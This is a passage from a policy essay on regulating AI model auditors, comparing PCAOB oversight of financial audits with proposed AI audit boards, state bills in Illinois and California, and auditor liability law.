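The rates also don't describe all of a firm's audits. The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, explains in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that inspectors concentrate on selected audits and areas of risk, so the results may not be comparable between firms or years. The trade body has an interest in making bad results look less serious, but it is right about the sampling, and the same caution applies to good results.

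Inspectors faulted 18 of 64 Ernst & Young audits in 2024 and three of 64 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. If inspectors had chosen audits at random and the firm's work had been equally good in both years, a gap this wide would appear by chance less than once in 1,000 tries. The firm may have improved, or the inspectors may have chosen easier audits or become more lenient.

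It is reasonable to suspect leniency because the PCAOB has been under pressure. Its chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board brought 37 disciplinary actions that year, most of them before she left, and that its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million. Ellis (2026) describes a "defanged" regulator with new leaders and a smaller budget. But the Big Four's rate had already fallen in the 2024 inspections, and the board still faulted a third of the audits it examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, so some of the improvement is probably real. Outsiders can't tell how much, because the board keeps the working papers confidential and doesn't name the companies whose audits it inspected.

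The PCAOB's legal status is secure for now. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but the final law omitted that provision. The board was still publishing inspection reports in August 2026, under a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis. A regulator for AI auditors would be vulnerable too, because whoever appoints its members and approves its budget can weaken it without changing any auditing standard.

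### Confidentiality and a small market

The threat of publication gives audit firms a reason to fix problems in their quality controls. In its report on KPMG, the PCAOB (2026) explains that the law forbids it to publish criticisms of a firm's quality controls unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. In 2026, the PCAOB released withheld parts of two earlier reports because the criticisms had not been dealt with in time.

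Giving firms time to fix problems before telling the public could work for AI evaluators. For example, if an inspector found that a firm lets evaluators join a developer the week after testing its model, the inspector could give the firm a year to change its policy.

Clients' identities would be harder to hide in AI auditing than in financial auditing. Inspectors can describe a poor financial audit of an unnamed manufacturer because there are thousands of manufacturers, but readers could work out which frontier developer's model was tested for biological weapons risks in June. A regulator would have to either remove so much detail that other auditors learned little or accept that readers would identify the developer. However, the small market would also let inspectors examine every audit of a frontier developer instead of a sample.

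### Three proposals for AI

Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. They also recommend that AI evaluators set up an accreditation programme, with several tiers of certificate and endorsements for specialities, and that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public analysis of audit quality. Evaluators and funders could start the accreditation programme and the analysis without waiting for a law, though AI companies that paid for the analysis would be helping to fund judgements of their own auditors.

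*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin et al., 2025) proposes a permanent board that would keep revising the rules for AI audits. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) argues that the government should require audits by professional auditors, who would examine the data, the model and how a company uses it.

| System | Who writes the rules | Who can remove an auditor | How the rules stay current |
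|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB | The board, with SEC approval | The board, subject to appeal | Formal amendments, which can take years |
| Brundage and colleagues | A non-profit, with final government approval | The non-profit, by revoking accreditation | The non-profit is meant to move as fast as the industry |
| Manheim and colleagues | A board that developers, auditors, regulators and the public help to shape | Undecided, because the founders would choose whether the board accredits auditors | Continuous revision and guidance on new cases |
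| Farley and Lansang | Auditors follow established standards under government oversight | Presumably the government | Government oversight as the profession develops |

The proposal from Brundage and colleagues is the strongest on enforcement, because somebody could stop a bad auditor from working. But final government approval, which gives the standards legitimacy, also slows them down. When the PCAOB started in 2003, it temporarily adopted the profession's existing standards. One of them, from the early 1990s, covered letters asking customers to confirm what they owe. The board asked for views on replacing it in 2009 but didn't replace it until 2023, and an AI standard that took 14 years to revise would be useless.

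Manheim and colleagues focus on how quickly audit standards can become outdated. They point out that ChatGPT acquired a new underlying model, the ability to read images and the ability to generate them in less than a year, so a standard written for the first version would soon have been inadequate. In early 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which linked several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. Nobody had changed the model, but an auditor who had assessed it as a program that only answered questions would have missed what people could now do with it.

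They want the board to give auditors guidance when such cases appear, as the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) does for accountants. FASB is an imperfect precedent because it writes accounting rules rather than auditing standards, but it shows that a standing body can answer a new question without rewriting all its rules. An AI board could seek government approval for lasting rules on independence and evidence while issuing technical guidance on its own authority.

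The proposal is less clear about who would control the board. Manheim and colleagues criticise developers' own groups for letting the industry decide the standards, but they want developers in the coalition that designs the board. They leave the board's funding and governance to that coalition, and accept that the board wouldn't by itself prevent regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body meant to restrain it. They are also inconsistent about the board's power. They write in one place that audits should provide transparency and leave requirements to lawmakers, and in another that standards groups should define tests a model must pass before its development or release can continue. Developers would fight much harder over who sits on the board if it could stop a release, because it would then be a regulator.

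One of their suggested rules would require auditors to report a dangerous failure even if the developer fixes it before release. This is stricter than anything in financial auditing, though they think financial auditors already work this way. If the machine-tool maker corrects the $3 million order before publishing its accounts, the auditor can give a clean opinion and tell only the board's audit committee about the error. The stricter rule still makes sense for AI, because retraining a model is a less certain fix than moving an order to the right year.

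Farley and Lansang give the example of an insurer that advertises "the fairest rates possible" but charges more in certain parts of town. Customers can complain about their own premiums but can't see why they are high. An auditor with access to the insurer's systems finds that the model relies on data from a time when those areas had more young drivers. This is a good argument for compulsory audits, because an insurer with something to hide wouldn't volunteer for one.

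In the example, however, the auditor also plans the repair, introduces new controls at the insurer and monitors compliance in later audits. This creates a self-review threat, so a government that made audits compulsory would need to forbid auditors from doing such work or require a different firm for the second audit.

### What the states have done

Illinois has gone further than the voluntary White House Accord. From 2028, its law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to have annual audits by financially independent auditors.

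These two requirements set how often audits happen and rule out some conflicts of interest. But a financially independent auditor can still be incompetent, and an annual cycle is slow for companies that release new models several times a year. For the law to produce comparable reports, someone must also decide what training auditors need, how much evidence is enough and what the public can read.

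California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to get an annual audit starting in 2026 and publish a redacted copy of the report. The lead auditor would have had to sign the report, which would have covered any violations and the developer's internal controls. Auditors would have had to follow "best practices" until a state agency wrote binding rules.

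Two later California bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, deal with the auditors themselves. Legislators amended both after introducing them, so the details below describe early versions and may differ from the final texts.

A draft of AB 1405, from the California Legislature, describes a public registry of AI auditors. Auditors would give their contact details, the types of AI system they audit and a description of their services in no more than 200 words. They could also list any qualifications and accreditations they "wish" to provide. An auditor with none could therefore enrol, though a careful client would notice that none were listed.

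Auditors must also submit a standard operating procedure detailed enough for someone else to judge whether their audits follow "generally accepted industry best practices". AI auditors have few generally accepted practices, so this requirement wouldn't tell them how to work, but the written procedure would be useful in a dispute. If a client chose the test cases when the procedure said the auditor would, a complainant could show that the auditor had broken its own rules without proving what the whole industry accepts. A registry like this gives the public information about auditors, but people would need a separate rule to get the audit results.

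SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let California's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Each organisation would submit a plan for reducing serious risks and set its own requirements for developers. The attorney general could withdraw approval if an organisation ignored its plan, lost its independence from the industry, or used methods that new technology had made obsolete. This last power is an unusual way to keep standards current, because the state could remove a certifier whose tests no longer worked without writing better ones itself. But the state would need staff who could recognise an obsolete test, and if the certifier contested the decision, proving that the test was obsolete could take longer than developing the next model.

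Under the same version, a developer whose certified model injured someone or damaged property could have used the certificate as a defence in court. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification. If several organisations offered certificates, developers would also have had a strong reason to choose the most lenient one, because each certificate would have given the same legal protection.

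### What security auditors asked for

Some audit firms want stricter rules for themselves. In November 2026, Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, called for minimum qualifications, open methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on audit quality. She wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start, and reports to state what the auditor examined and what was left out. She also warned that small developers might be unable to afford an expensive audit process, and said that requirements should match the risks.

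Three days later, Patrick Sullivan, a vice-president at the security audit firm A-LIGN, made a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). He wants the accord to include rules for auditors like him, and argues that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, whom careless ones can otherwise undercut. Sullivan also leads the group that wrote a "body of knowledge", an outline of what AI auditors should know, according to A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* (2025).

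Both firms sell security and AI audits. They already have trained staff and accreditations, so rules requiring these would cost them less than they would cost a new competitor. But Sullivan's argument about undercutting doesn't depend on his motives. Suppose a thorough audit costs $400,000 and a superficial one costs $100,000. If a developer's customers can't tell the reports apart, the developer has little reason to pay the extra $300,000, and the thorough firm must cut its work or lose the client. The independent quality checks Desai requests would help customers tell the difference, but would also expose her own firm to criticism.

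### Whether to write standards early

Audits have already begun, so waiting for better methods leaves developers free to choose among auditors with different tests. They can then get a favourable report even if no auditor makes a mistake. If one firm tests a model's safeguards in ten languages and another only in English, a developer with a weak Vietnamese filter can hire the second and get an honest, favourable report. This can happen even with a precise formula. In its hiring-tool law, New York City defined the impact ratio but let employers limit the data.

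Standards written too early can also do harm. Germany's catalogue for AI cloud services, for example, came out too soon to cover prompt injection. Manheim and colleagues add that a numerical limit tends to become a target. If the limit allows a model to comply with 1 per cent of harmful requests, a developer that has reached 0.9 per cent has less reason to spend money on reaching 0.1 per cent. A fixed test can also leak into developers' training data, after which a good score means very little.

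Formal requirements also favour large firms. If accreditation and inspections cost an audit firm $1 million a year, a firm with 50 clients pays $20,000 per client and a firm with two pays $500,000. Financial auditing offers some evidence of this. DeFond and Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies in the years after Sarbanes–Oxley. The firms that left tended to do worse work than those that stayed, so clients may have been better off. But AI auditing has far fewer firms to lose. A small group of biologists might be the best available judges of a test of an AI system's weapons knowledge, even if they can't afford a compliance department.

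Much of this disagreement is about tests, which go out of date quickly. Rules about auditors' conduct last longer because they don't depend on which model is current. Auditors should choose their own samples, keep records that another auditor can check, state what access the developer refused, and not test safeguards they designed. Lawmakers could adopt these rules now without much risk of preserving a bad method. Auditors following them would also have caught several of the problems in New York.

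Lawmakers have less reason to write particular tests into law. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* warns that rules covering every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete. A board could instead publish a short set of common tests, each of which would expire after a year unless the board voted to keep it. Auditors would run these tests and add their own. Readers could then compare developers on the common tests, and auditors could still look for new problems. The board would have to keep some of the test questions secret and replace them often to limit leaks.

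Until such a board exists, auditors can at least disclose what they did. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommends in *Ecosystem Requirements* and related guidance that auditors without agreed standards "show their work", including their choice of methods and how they decide whether they are independent. The developer with the weak Vietnamese filter could still hire the firm that tests only in English, but the disclosure would let a customer in Hanoi see the omission.

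Broad principles alone won't make audits consistent. Manheim and colleagues prefer them to detailed rules because auditors can adapt them to new systems. But European auditors of large online platforms already have a principle that samples should be representative, and their first audits used very different methods. A useful rule would also require auditors to explain how they drew the sample and which users it left out.

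### Auditor liability

Lawsuits could hold auditors accountable where no regulator does. ForHumanity, the non-profit that certifies AI auditors, told NTIA that certified auditors should be liable for "false assurance of compliance". An auditor who might have to pay damages for a careless report has a reason to refuse work when the fee or schedule is too small for a careful audit. Courts can also hear these cases before anyone has agreed on a technical standard.

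However, the injured person may have no right to sue. In the 1920s the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified a balance sheet showing that an insolvent rubber importer was worth more than $1 million. A company called Ultramares lent the importer money and lost it. In 1931 New York's highest court held that Ultramares couldn't sue the accountants for carelessness because it wasn't their client, though it could still try to prove fraud. The judges feared that one mistake could otherwise make an accountant liable to an unlimited number of strangers. Many courts have since allowed claims by readers whom the auditor knew would rely on the report, but a hospital that found an AI audit on a developer's website might still be unable to sue the auditor for carelessness.

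Even with a right to sue, the hospital would normally have to show that a competent auditor would have done better. Courts judge accountants partly by their profession's standards, but an AI auditor could argue that its field had no standards to violate. Liability therefore works better alongside standards than in place of them. It is also limited by what the auditor can pay. An evaluation firm with $10 million in insurance and assets has no more to lose from a disaster that costs $5 billion than from one that costs $10 million. Some auditors would respond to the threat of lawsuits by adding warnings and narrowing the scope of their reports, which would protect them without making anyone safer.

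Lawmakers could make such claims easier to prove without holding auditors responsible for every failure. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy newly issued shares can sue the auditor if the accounts it certified for the sale were materially wrong. The auditor can avoid liability by showing that it made a reasonable investigation. Under a similar rule for AI, the auditor would have to show from its working papers that it ran the tests described in its report and had good reason to believe the results. This would protect an auditor that ran 3,000 careful tests and missed a one-in-a-million failure, but not one that signed a conclusion written by the client.
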